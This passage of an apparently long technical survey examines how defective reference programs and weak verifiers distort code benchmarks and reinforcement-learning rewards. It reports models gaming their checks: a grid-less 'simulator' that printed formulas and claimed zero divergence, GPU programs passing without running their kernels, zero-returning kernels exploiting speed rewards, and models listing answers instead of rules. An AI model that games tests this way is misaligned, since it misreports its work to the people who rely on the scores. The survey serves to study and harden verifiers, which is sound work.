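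Documentation settles some of these cases. Sameni's project, for example, checked apparent errors in the C code against the WFDB manuals to find the intended behaviour. Otherwise, the decision depends on who would suffer from a change. A new checksum rule would affect existing files, whose owners can't easily rewrite them. Removing the assumed sampling rate breaks some old scripts, but their users see an error message and can add the rate. Keeping it leads to wrong results that nobody notices.

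A sensible correction can make some outputs worse. One record in a heart-rhythm database doesn't state its units. The C program gives the units as millivolts, which happens to be right, while Sameni's version gives them as "not defined".

### ProgramBench and MirrorCode

Benchmark designers can avoid such decisions by declaring that the old program is always right. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. A model receives the compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code for a program that behaves the same way. It can run the original any number of times but cannot read its code or use the internet.

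A language-model agent created the tests by trying inputs on the original programs and recording how the programs behaved. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. None of the nine models in the study passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

Yang and colleagues treat the original program as "the complete specification". They argue this is fair because a model can discover any tested behaviour by running the program. They also found that people disagree about which behaviour is meaningful and which is an accident of the implementation. For instance, whether the eighth decimal of a result matters depends on what the result is used for, such as steering a satellite.

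When a benchmark treats the original program as the specification, the program's behavior overrides its documentation, and tests that reveal its bugs are revised or discarded. Suppose a tool is documented as sorting its output, but it puts the last line in the wrong place. If an agent writes a test from the documentation, the original will fail it. The agent then has to revise the test, and the benchmark discards it if the original still fails. A revised test that the original passes may well require the misplaced line.

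Rarely used parts of a program are a likely place for such bugs, and the tests reach many of those parts. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and kept adding inputs to run lines not yet covered. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average. The model rebuilding the program has to find the same behaviour without reading the source code.

Yang and colleagues checked the tests for other faults. To remove tests that were too easy, they ran a dummy program and discarded every test it passed. They also looked for tests that were impossible to pass, and found none that used an undocumented option in any of the 200 tasks. For five programs, including a calculator and a map-projection library, the output could plausibly depend on details such as rounding, but the tests did not check those details. None of these checks covered bugs in the original programs.

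*MirrorCode* is a similar benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR. It has 25 original programs, and a rebuilt version must match the original's output exactly on every test. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but strictly did not solve the task, because they failed an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations.

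Epoch AI doesn't report whether gotree's output for that edge case is right. If it isn't, a correct version would fail the same test and would not count as a solution either.

Epoch AI describes MirrorCode's hidden tests and the risk that models have memorised the original code, but does not mention checking the 25 programs for bugs. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers checked four programs by hand to see whether a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them, and looked for programs whose behaviour and documentation come close to a specification. This probably excludes some very odd programs, but a program can be feasible to rebuild and still contain bugs.

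For a test of how well models can imitate software, this may be acceptable, because a faithful copy includes the bugs.

### Seven ports of one C package

A port that people will use for medical data needs a more careful approach to defects in the original. Sameni had AI assistants rebuild the WFDB package in Python, C++, Rust, Julia, R, MATLAB/Octave and Kotlin. The original C code was the reference, even where its documentation differed. But Sameni decided to depart from the C package where it could mislead users or lose their data.

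One departure concerns annotations, which mark events in a recording, such as individual heartbeats. If a program writes them out of order, the C library runs a separate program, sortann, to sort them. If an annotation at the very start of the recording is written after later ones, sortann loses it and the annotations written after it. For example, if a program writes annotations for times 5, 0 and 3, in that order, the sorted file should contain 0, 3 and 5, but it contains only the one for time 5.

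This bug can distort other programs' grades. Researchers test heartbeat detectors using annotations as the right answers. If an annotation file has lost two of its three heartbeats, a detector that finds all three appears to have raised two false alarms.

A port that keeps all three annotations differs from the C package, so it would fail an ordinary comparison. Sameni therefore added the deliberate changes to a second copy of the C programs. This patched copy supplied the expected results for a suite of 1,098 test cases. Each case runs one command-line tool and compares its printed output, error messages, exit status and files with the expected results, byte for byte.

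The suite makes an exception for files in FLAC, a compression format. Two correct programs can encode the same samples as different FLAC files, so the tests decode the files and compare the samples.

All seven ports passed all 1,098 cases. How much this shows depends on where the expected result came from:

| Cases | Source of the expected result | Error that the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
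| Behaviour taken over from the C package | code that people have used for up to four decades | a C bug that the port copied |
| Deliberate changes | the patched copy | a mistake made in both the patch and the ports |
| 20 cases in which the C programs crash or give machine-dependent results | one of the seven ports | any mistake in that port that the others share |

The deliberate changes have weaker support because the project made each one in the Python port and the patched copy before adding it to the other languages. If the project misunderstood how to order two annotations with the same time, for example, the patched copy and all seven ports could produce the same wrong order. In the 20 special cases, the expected answers came from one port, so that port would pass whatever it did.

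### Differences shared by all seven ports

Late in the project, Sameni also used differential fuzzing. The fuzzer created random recordings, picked a tool and options at random, and ran the C program and the ports on them. If only some ports differed from C, the cause was an error in those ports. If all seven agreed but differed from C, Sameni attributed the difference to the C code.

Differences of this second kind revealed several real bugs. Some C programs read memory before storing anything in it, or after giving it back to the system, so their results depended on whatever the memory contained. Others had integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Seven programs in other languages would not reproduce these accidental results, so comparing them with the C programs is a good way to find such bugs.

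In general, however, seven votes against one are weaker evidence than they seem. Claude Opus 5.5 translated all seven ports from the same C files, and the later ones followed the structure of the Python port. Suppose the chance of misreading a particular C function is 1%. Seven independent translators would all misread it about once in 100 trillion cases. If the other six followed the Python port's reading, all seven would misread it once in 100.

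Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without sharing any code, and these ports had much more in common than the students' programs did. Tang, Chen and colleagues use the term "mirror bugs" for similar bugs in versions of an application in different languages (*Understanding Mirror Bugs in Multiple-Language Projects*). If all seven ports acquired the same mirror bug during translation, it would look exactly like an error in C.

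Sameni's project had some protection against this because it reproduced and examined every difference. Anyone can confirm a read of uninitialised memory by looking at the C code, without relying on the vote. The assistants also had instructions never to change an expected result to make a port pass, and to report, with evidence, any expected result they suspected was wrong.

The opposite failure, in which a port copies a bug from the original, is harder to prevent. A faithful translation of sortann would lose the same annotations as the C program, and the fuzzer would report nothing. To find such a bug, someone has to compare the program with what it should do, as the project did when it checked suspicious C code against the manuals.

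Random testing also misses rare differences. In the last round of corrections, the C++, Rust and Python ports each had to run at least 2,000 random cases without a difference, and the other four ports at least 600. If the cases are independent, 2,000 of them have a 95% chance of exposing a difference that affects 0.15% of such cases, and 600 have the same chance of exposing one that affects 0.5%. Sameni published the cases in which the fuzzer found differences but not the fuzzer itself, so others cannot run it for longer.

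### Keeping the old behaviour as an option

Sameni's ports also have a legacy mode, enabled by adding "--legacy" to a command, which restores the original behaviour, including the assumed sampling rate and the sorting bug. A second suite of 877 cases compares this mode with the unmodified C programs, and all seven ports passed it.

For the annotations written at times 5, 0 and 3, a port has to give two different answers:

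| Mode | Reference | Annotations in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | patched C programs | 0, 3, 5 |
| Legacy | original C programs | 5 |

Someone who wants to check a published result can reproduce it in legacy mode, then repeat the analysis in normal mode to see whether the missing annotations changed the conclusion.

The two modes also remove the conflict from the grading. A port that loses annotations fails in normal mode, and one that keeps them fails in legacy mode, so the required behaviour is clear in each test. The legacy mode results are stronger evidence of a faithful port, because the project did not alter the programs that supplied the expected results.

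The drawback is that the project has to maintain and test known bugs in seven languages. A user who picks legacy mode by mistake also gets the old errors, and Sameni advises against using that mode for new work.

### Twenty-eight defects in ReviveBench

In ReviveBench's other thirteen tasks, the specification instead takes priority over the reference program, so if the two conflict, the reference is wrong. A model has to build an engine, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a written specification and three worked examples, without access to existing software of that kind.

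The expected answers come partly from established engineering tools and certified values. For the business systems, such as accounting, Liu and colleagues wrote the reference programs themselves. The verifiers are hidden from the models.

While building and auditing the benchmark, Liu and colleagues recorded 28 defects in its verifiers. Twenty-four rejected correct work, two accepted incorrect work, and the paper does not classify the other two. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. After a repair, they regraded the existing submissions if the specification was unchanged, and reran the models if the repair had added information to the specification.

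As with students' complaints about graders, wrong rejections attract more attention than wrong passes, so the ratio of 24 to 2 doesn't mean that false negatives are twelve times as common. Liu and colleagues caution that the numbers reflect the history of their audit.

#### Why the calibration run missed a timing error

Liu and colleagues put each reference through a calibration run, which can reveal a crash, a random output or a broken comparison rule. But if the reference itself supplied the expected output, the run cannot reveal a wrong answer, as with the median function.

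One reference had such an error in its timing and recorded events one scan later than the specification required. A scan is one round of an industrial controller's work, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The reference passed every calibration run, and the error was discovered only when three language models produced byte-identical logs that recorded events one scan earlier than the reference did.

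The specification already contained a worked example with the right timing. Running the reference on that example and comparing the result with the text would have revealed the error before any model attempted the task. Liu and colleagues now recommend that each reference be stored with a test whose expected answer a person has worked out by hand. An answer copied from the reference's own output would repeat any error in the reference.

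#### When the candidates agree with one another

The identical logs are an example of candidate consensus, in which separately produced candidates agree with one another but disagree with the reference. Looking for it takes little work because it requires only existing submissions, and finding it led Liu and colleagues to three investigations.

In another case, three models calculated the same foreign-currency amounts, which differed from the reference's because the reference used a scale factor that was missing from the specification. Suppose, for example, that a specification lists an exchange rate of 1.0850 as 10,850 and omits the scale factor. A program that multiplies 200 cents by the listed rate gets 2,170,000, while a reference that also divides by 10,000 gets 217.

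The reference's amount may be the sensible one, but the specification omits the factor, and the models had no other source for it. A vote among the candidates would not settle which amount is correct, because the fault is in the specification. Adding the factor there would make the task fair, but the models would then need another attempt.

The polygon case shows why a majority of candidates should not replace the reference's answer. For a polygon whose edges cross, four candidates agreed on a number that differed from the reference's, and the reference was right. The program that generated the test case repaired the polygon before measuring its area, but the program that graded the submissions did not.

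For example, a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), joined in that order, looks like a bow tie made of two triangles, each with an area of 1. The standard formula for a polygon's area adds up positive and negative contributions according to the direction of the edges, so the two triangles cancel out and the formula gives 0. A program that first splits the shape at the crossing gets 2.

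When one verifier contains two such rules, a candidate that draws the right shape can still appear to have the wrong area. If Liu and colleagues had accepted the majority's number, they would have replaced a correct answer and left the real fault in place. They now check that the generator and the grader measure the same quantity before calling a reference wrong.

The candidates can also share a mistake, and Ma and colleagues found that language models' errors are more alike than people's. Consensus is therefore a good reason to investigate whether the fault is in the reference, the specification, the grading code or the candidates.

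Repeated failures by a single model can also point to defects in the verifier. Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a drawing task at each of five reasoning-effort settings, the highest of which cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Defects in the verifier caused both failures. After the repair, the model scored 31 at every setting, which left no room for extra reasoning to improve the score. Before the repair, someone could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help with the last two operations.

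#### Thresholds that no correct method reaches

A reference's answer can be right while its tolerance is too tight for programs that follow the specification. Suppose a specification requires the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 to be calculated by dividing it into ten strips and treating each as a trapezium. This method gives 0.3350, while the exact area is 0.3333. If the reference uses the exact formula and the tolerance is 0.001, every program that follows the instructions fails, even though the reference passes its calibration run.

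To find such cases, Liu and colleagues introduced an achievability probe, in which they solve each test case by the method the specification prescribes, record the error, and compare it with the tolerance. The first time, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet. They also deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

The probe needs an additional solution for each task, which is more work than running the reference again. It also misses an error if the solution's author and the reference's author misread the specification in the same way. The probe tests whether correct work can pass, so it doesn't detect a tolerance that is too loose.

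#### Incorrect work that passed

Both false positives came from the rules for awarding marks. Three criteria required a candidate to pass at least 90% of the cases. One of them covered thirteen circuit designs, so a candidate could fail one design, score 92%, and still receive full marks. The verifier for these designs used a mathematical solver that either proves two circuits equivalent or finds an input on which they differ, so the candidate passed despite a proven error in one design.

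Liu and colleagues conclude that percentage thresholds are wrong where a single failure proves an error. But in a separate experiment, they accepted a set of programming tools that matched a reference interpreter on 298 of 300 random programs. The two mismatches need an explanation, since they could come from the tools, the interpreter or a gap in the specification.

The more serious false positive was in a task to write a fluid flow simulator. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow from cell to cell. The specification gave formulas for the exact solution to some test cases. The verifier also checked the divergence, which measures whether fluid appears or disappears and should be zero here, but it used the value the candidate reported.

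One candidate was a 134-line program with no grid. It evaluated the printed formulas and always reported a divergence of zero. The original submission failed, but it received full marks after Liu and colleagues renamed one output field and changed no calculations. An earlier version of their paper had presented passes on this task as evidence that models had written real simulators, and they withdrew that claim.

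The three strongest models had written real simulators of 477 to 1,560 lines of code. Liu and colleagues learned this by reading the programs, because the scores would have been the same without a simulator. They had already avoided this problem in a task about arranging the parts of a computer chip, where the verifier calculates the total wire length from the submitted layout and rejects a candidate whose reported length doesn't match.

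## 2024 to 2026: effects on repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

A wrong verdict makes a benchmark score inaccurate, but it does more harm in repeated sampling and reinforcement learning. In repeated sampling, a language model writes programs until one passes, and the user receives that program. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward that changes how the model writes later programs. Both methods favour any program the verifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

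### Sampling until a program passes

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts every correct program and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is its false-positive rate. An attempt produces a correct program that passes with probability p, and a wrong program that passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted programs that are right is therefore

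p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and a wrong program has a 5% chance of being accepted, an attempt yields an accepted correct program 10% of the time and an accepted wrong one 4.5% of the time, so 69% of accepted programs are right. Ten attempts give a 79% chance that at least one program passes, and fifty give more than 99.9%, but the first program to pass is right 69% of the time in either case.

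A defective reference also causes false negatives. If the verifier rejects a share g of the correct programs, the formula becomes

p(1 − g) / (p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f).

With the defective median reference and 100 random lists, the probability g of rejecting a correct program is about 0.63, which lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct from 69% to 45%. If the grader reuses one fixed set of lists that includes a two-element list, g is 1 and every accepted program is wrong. An always-pass oracle accepts every wrong program (f = 1) and rejects no correct ones (g = 0), so the share is p, the same as without checking.

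*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that more attempts cannot overcome false positives. It treats false negatives as less serious, because a model can keep trying until a correct program passes. The paper mentions that a verifier might reject every correct program, but says it is unclear whether this happens in practice. This could happen with HumanEval's date-checking task. If a fixed test set includes 31 December and takes its expected answer from the defective original reference, no correct function will pass.

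### Weaker models and more attempts

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and MBPP. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, then used EvalPlus's extended tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

The less often a model succeeded on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single program from GPT-4o. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o by making more attempts, however much computing time it gets. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

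Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the formula predicts some of the pattern without that assumption. If f is 0.05 for both models, 95% of accepted programs are correct for a model that succeeds half the time, compared with 69% for one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

The formula describes a single task. Across several tasks, extra attempts can make the accepted programs worse on average, because the model has usually solved the easy tasks already. Suppose a benchmark has one task that a model solves 90% of the time and another that it solves 1%, and f is 0.05 for both.

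| Attempts | Tasks with a right accepted program | Tasks with a wrong accepted program | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 42.8% |
| Unlimited | 58.1% | 41.9% | 16.3% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after one attempt here rather than continue indefinitely. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs, setting the harm of a wrong program between 0 and 8 times the benefit of a right one. Even when computing time was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the model was weak and the harm was large, it was sometimes zero, so the user was better off without the model.

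These results depend on the extended tests being right. Stroebl and colleagues argue that if those tests also miss errors, the true gaps are larger. But the extended tests can reject correct programs, which makes the gaps look larger than they are. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only 48% were verifiably wrong. Others failed because of faulty extra tests, illegal inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. The programs came from one small model during training, so the share may differ for the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested. Their general argument still holds, but their figures for MBPP probably overstate the problem.

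Later theory refines the limit for verifiers that return a score instead of a pass or fail. Users of these verifiers can accept fewer wrong programs by requiring a higher score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the best achievable accuracy depends on how many correct answers still pass when almost no wrong ones do. Experiments with only a few attempts cannot predict that accuracy.

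### A reward that favours the bug

Unlike repeated sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities for its possible outputs. Training raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward and lowers the probability of the others.

Consider a policy that can write only two programs for the median task. With probability q it writes a correct function, and otherwise it writes a copy of the reference's two-element bug. With 100 random lists, the correct function passes 37% of the time and the copy always passes. If a pass earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

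R = 0.37q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.63q.

Training doesn't adjust q directly. It adjusts a number θ that can take any value and from which the policy computes q, usually with q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises q by q(1 − q) times that increase, so the gradient of the expected reward is

dR/dθ = −0.63q(1 − q).

This is negative whenever the policy has some chance of writing each program. Training follows the gradient towards higher reward, so it lowers θ and the copy becomes more common.

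| Probability q of the correct program | Expected reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | −0.057 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.158 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.006 |

The reward more than doubles while the share of correct programs falls from 90% to 1%, so someone who watches only the reward would miss the decline. Ray, who mainly studies fuzzing reward verifiers, produced a similar result in a small simulation that selected among ready-made answers to arithmetic problems. The average reward from a buggy verifier reached 0.97, but a stricter verifier accepted only 15% of the answers.

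Adding tests makes training move towards the bug faster, while using fewer slows this movement but doesn't reverse it. The factor of 0.63 falls to 0.05 with five lists and rises to almost 1 with 1,000.

If q is exactly 1, the model never writes the copy and so never receives a reward for it, which makes the gradient 0. This is less likely when the model can see the reference.

### Random and systematic errors

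Many studies of faulty rewards use a simpler kind of error, in which the verifier reverses some verdicts at random. A correct program then earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − g.

If the false positive and false negative rates are both 15%, J, which is 1 minus their sum, is 0.7. Correct programs still get more reward on average, so training still improves the model, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models grading errors using these two rates. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its analysis, training improves the model if J is positive, makes no progress if J is 0, and makes the model collapse if J is negative. In the paper's experiments on writing code, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

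In the two-program example, f is 1 and g is 0.63, so J is −0.63. Averaging over many tasks would hide this negative value. If 99 other tasks have perfect graders, the average J is 0.98, yet training on the example task still moves towards the bug. Random errors tend to cancel out over repeated attempts, because they favour a wrong program on one attempt and a right one on the next. Repetition doesn't help with a defective reference, because it favours the same wrong program every time.

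In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a perfect verifier, and added errors to the verifier's verdicts. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

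Systematic false positives did more harm. In some runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the result depended on the word. The models could include one word and still do careful arithmetic, but they stopped improving before they reached the accuracy of normal training. Another word led them to write answers with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. A low error rate at the start of training did not prevent this harm, because the models learned to trigger the error.

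The copied median bug has both properties that Egashira and colleagues associate with collapse. It earns more reward than the correct answer, and the policy already writes it noticeably often. A bug that models rarely reproduce might do little harm.

There is also evidence that training can withstand many bad verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 76% to 72%. Those errors were unrelated from question to question, as bugs in separately written references might be. But another model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were reversed. Results on this benchmark also need caution, because some models in the same family appear to have seen its questions before. One of them gained 21 points from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones.

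### Tasks that every program passes

A degenerate reference can also produce a reward that teaches nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the rewards within that group. An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

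where r is the attempt's reward. If every program passes, every r equals the mean, so all the advantages are 0 and the task contributes no gradient. The same happens if every program fails. Before that point, some programs will crash or return something other than the expected constant, and training discourages those. After that, the task uses computing time without changing the model.

A loose tolerance can have the same effect. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so almost every attempt was rewarded and learning stalled. Training could collapse when the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the right number, even though this rule accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one. A plausible reason is that the safest guess then lies to one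 side of the right answer.

Rewarding speed can create a gradient even when every program passes. Kevin, a model trained to write GPU programs, received a score of 0.3 plus the speedup for each correct program (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025, *Kevin*). In KernelBench's problem 80, where the right output is always zero, a program that does the computation with a speedup of 1.1 would earn 1.4, while a program that returns zeros 34 times as fast as PyTorch would earn 34.3. The gradient therefore favours skipping the computation.

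Limiting the largest reward may not help much, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If one program in a group of 16 returns zeros and the other 15 each receive a reward of 1.4, the advantage of the program that returns zeros is √15, or about 3.9, whether its reward is 34.3 or 3.3.

Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin on 180 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and used the other 20 in their evaluation. Unless they changed or replaced the three constant-output tasks, each was used for either training or evaluation.

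### Checks for invalid GPU programs

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a verifier fault can hold back training for GPU code. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs in Triton, a language for GPU programming, and rewarded it for correctness and speed. Some programs earned rewards without running the GPU code they contained. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore recorded which GPU code ran, and counted a program as incorrect if none of its GPU code did.

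It then trained the model with and without this check, keeping the other settings the same, and applied the check when evaluating both versions. It measured the share of Level 2 programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. The version trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the version trained with it kept improving and ended with a higher share.

An earlier system, AutoTriton, checked only for a text marker that identifies Triton code. In *Dr. Kernel*'s evaluation, about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs still relied on invalid shortcuts. It is harder for a program to pass a check of what it does at run time just by looking right.

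The fault in this experiment was in the surrounding test code, not in the references. The check would not repair a degenerate reference. On problem 80, a program that runs a small piece of Triton code to fill the output with zeros would pass the check. *Dr. Kernel* also limits the speedup used in the reward to 3, so the reward for that program could be at most 4, but the reward would be only 2.1 for a program that does the full computation with a speedup of 1.1.

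Kevin's training also used rule-based checks, for example against copying the PyTorch reference instead of writing GPU code. The trained model solved 82% of the evaluation tasks, up from 56% for its base model, QwQ-32B, when each model had 16 series of up to eight attempts. In an earlier run, a weaker model with 7 billion parameters turned to reward hacking and failed to learn. Baronio and colleagues conclude that a model needs to write some correct programs at the start. If it almost never does, shortcuts may be its only source of reward. The two runs used different base models, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the checks.

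### Verifiers that check too little

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which travel east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for the listed trains, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

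The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before it applies the answer, so a general rule still works but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the reward and the success under the stricter verifier rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while success under the stricter verifier levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The copy trained with the stricter verifier showed almost no gap.

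The expected directions were all correct, so the reference was not defective. The case resembles the ReLU test with only positive inputs. Helff and colleagues tested only one model of each kind on one family of puzzles. Still, the gap appeared only halfway through training, which is a reason to distrust short runs that look harmless.

Zhang found much less damage from weak tests. Five pairs of training runs used the same 250 MBPP tasks and 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each pair, one run used MBPP's original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred of EvalPlus's extra tests. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but after 400 steps the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The preregistered plan had defined any difference below 1.5 points as acceptable.

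In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs would have failed the extra tests, so training encouraged only such programs in those groups. But the share of rewards going to such programs didn't grow over time, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that, at least at this scale, the weak tests rewarded existing errors rather than introducing new ones.

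This result is less reassuring for defective references than for weak tests. Weak tests accept both correct and incorrect programs, so when a group contains both, they receive the same reward and training does not favor the incorrect ones. A defective reference accepts programs that reproduce its defect and rejects correct ones, so training favors the defective programs in every group that contains both.

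### Training on wrong references

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is the closest study of wrong references. Part of it covers Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. A grader typically runs the model's query and the question's reference query and compares the results, so the reference query acts as a small reference program. The study uses BIRD, a dataset known for its many wrong reference queries.

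Researchers took 600 of BIRD's training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They then trained five base models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models had 5% to 12% lower accuracy when trained on the originals.

The errors in BIRD were made by people, which makes the study more relevant than one with artificial noise. But they come partly from ambiguous questions, so the comparison measures the effect of faulty examples in general. The error rate is also far above the 9% for HumanEval's reference solutions.

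The other part of the study, on mathematics problems, suggests what happens at lower error rates. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with wrong answers written by a language model. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%, and with all of them wrong it fell by 9.8%. Several published methods for correcting noisy rewards did no better than ordinary GRPO. The wrong answers were mistakes that the model being trained was likely to make, like the copied bug in the two-program example.

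The table separates the training studies that involve wrong references from those that involve other faults.

| Study | Fault | Wrong reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | errors in human-written examples | yes, among other errors |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | wrong answers | yes, but an answer, not a program |
| Egashira and colleagues | artificial errors in the verdicts | no |
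| Zhang | too few tests | not the fault under study |
| Helff and colleagues | verifier checks labels instead of the rule | no |
| Liu and colleagues, *Dr. Kernel* | test code accepts programs whose GPU code never runs | no |
| Baronio and colleagues | shortcuts past the test code | no |

No controlled study appears to isolate the effect of training on a defective reference program. Such a study would train the same model twice on the same tasks and inputs, changing only whether the bugs in the references were corrected. None of the 16 training studies that Gupta and Joshi tabulate does this. The direction of the effect follows from the gradient, but its size in a real training run is unknown.

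### When model rankings survive

People who use a benchmark to choose between models may need only the correct ranking, not accurate scores. Defective references don't change the ranking if they lower every model's score by the same amount.

The effect of defective references on pass rates can be bounded. If 15 of HumanEval's 164 references are defective and determine the grades for their tasks, they can account for a lead of at most 15 tasks. In that worst case, the lower-ranked model's solutions to all 15 tasks are correct but fail, while the higher-ranked model's are incorrect but pass. In 2023, GPT-4 led ChatGPT by about 25 tasks, so it would stay ahead however those 15 were regraded. ChatGPT led Phind by only three tasks, so regrading could easily erase or reverse its lead.

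The worst case is unlikely if the models behave alike on the defective tasks, but they might not. If the models can see the reference, one may copy it faithfully and pass while another repairs it and fails. If the reference is hidden, a stronger model may write the correct program and fail, while a weaker one makes the same mistake as the reference and passes.

False positives can also change how models rank. If p is the share of a model's solutions that are correct and f is the share of its incorrect solutions that pass the tests, the measured pass rate is p + (1 − p)f. When f is the same for every model and below 1, a higher p always gives a higher score. But a model with a p of 0.50 and an f of 0.05 scores 52.5%, while one with a p of 0.45 and an f of 0.20 scores 56%. Stroebl and colleagues warn that limited tests can make comparisons between models misleading for this reason. Repeated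 sampling makes the comparison even less reliable, because with enough attempts both models will pass almost every task.

The limit applies only when each task counts for at most one point. An average speedup has no such limit, and removing flawed tasks cut Sakana's average from 3.13 to 1.49. One constant-output task can give a model a larger lead than dozens of programs that do the intended computation.

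A model trained on the reference programs can learn their bugs and gain points on the defective tasks that other models don't get. With 15 defective references out of 164, it could gain up to 9 percentage points without writing any more correct programs.

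## 2026: what probes and audits of graders found

The harm a faulty verifier does to scores and training depends on how often it accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones. Auditors can't measure these rates from ordinary submissions, because nobody knows in advance which ones are correct. They therefore use probes, which are candidate programs or inputs built so that the auditor already knows the right verdict.

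### Five kinds of probe

A null candidate does nothing or returns a fixed value, so it should fail. For the median task, it could return 0 for every list. If it passes, the verifier accepts programs that do no relevant work.

The choice of fixed value matters because if a broken reference returns 7 for every list, a candidate that returns 0 fails and the verifier looks sound. The auditor should therefore also run the reference on the grading inputs and build a candidate that always returns the reference's most common output. KernelBench's constant-output detector checked the references themselves for the same fault.

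A near-miss candidate is almost right but has one known error, such as a median function that fails only on lists of three elements. Writing one takes thought, whereas a program can make hundreds of mutants by altering single operators in the reference. Some mutants are harmless, so someone has to examine each one that passes. For instance, changing "less than" to "less than or equal" in the sorting step leaves every median the same.

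A verifier should accept an independently written correct solution and should normally reject the other four probes, so only the correct solution can show that a verifier rejects correct work.

| Probe | Right verdict | What the opposite verdict shows | What the right verdict leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null candidate | fail | programs that do no work can pass | another fixed value might pass |
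| Constant-output candidate | fail | the reference's outputs vary too little | programs that do part of the work might pass |
| Near-miss candidate | fail | the tests miss this error | the tests might miss other errors |
| Altered copy of the reference | usually fail | a gap in the tests, or a harmless alteration | the reference might have bugs of its own |
| Independent correct solution | pass | a fault in the verifier, or a mistake in the solution | other correct solutions might fail |

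A verifier that rejects everything gives the right verdict on the first four. Ray encountered this problem when testing jsonschema, a tool for checking structured data, on 80 faulty requests of the kind that language models send to other programs. The tool got a perfect score by accepting none of them, but it had failed to parse any of the 80. The set contained no correct requests to show whether the tool could accept anything.

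### How an oracle comes to pass everything

A constant reference is one cause of an always-pass oracle. Others lie in how the verifier runs the two programs and compares the results:

- Both programs crash. Many verifiers catch crashes so that one bad program doesn't stop the whole run. If the verifier records every crash as the output "error", and the reference crashes because a library is missing, any candidate that crashes agrees with it.
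- The outputs are invalid numbers. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. A rule that fails the candidate if the difference exceeds the tolerance therefore never fails it when the reference returns NaN. Some comparison functions also count two NaNs as equal.
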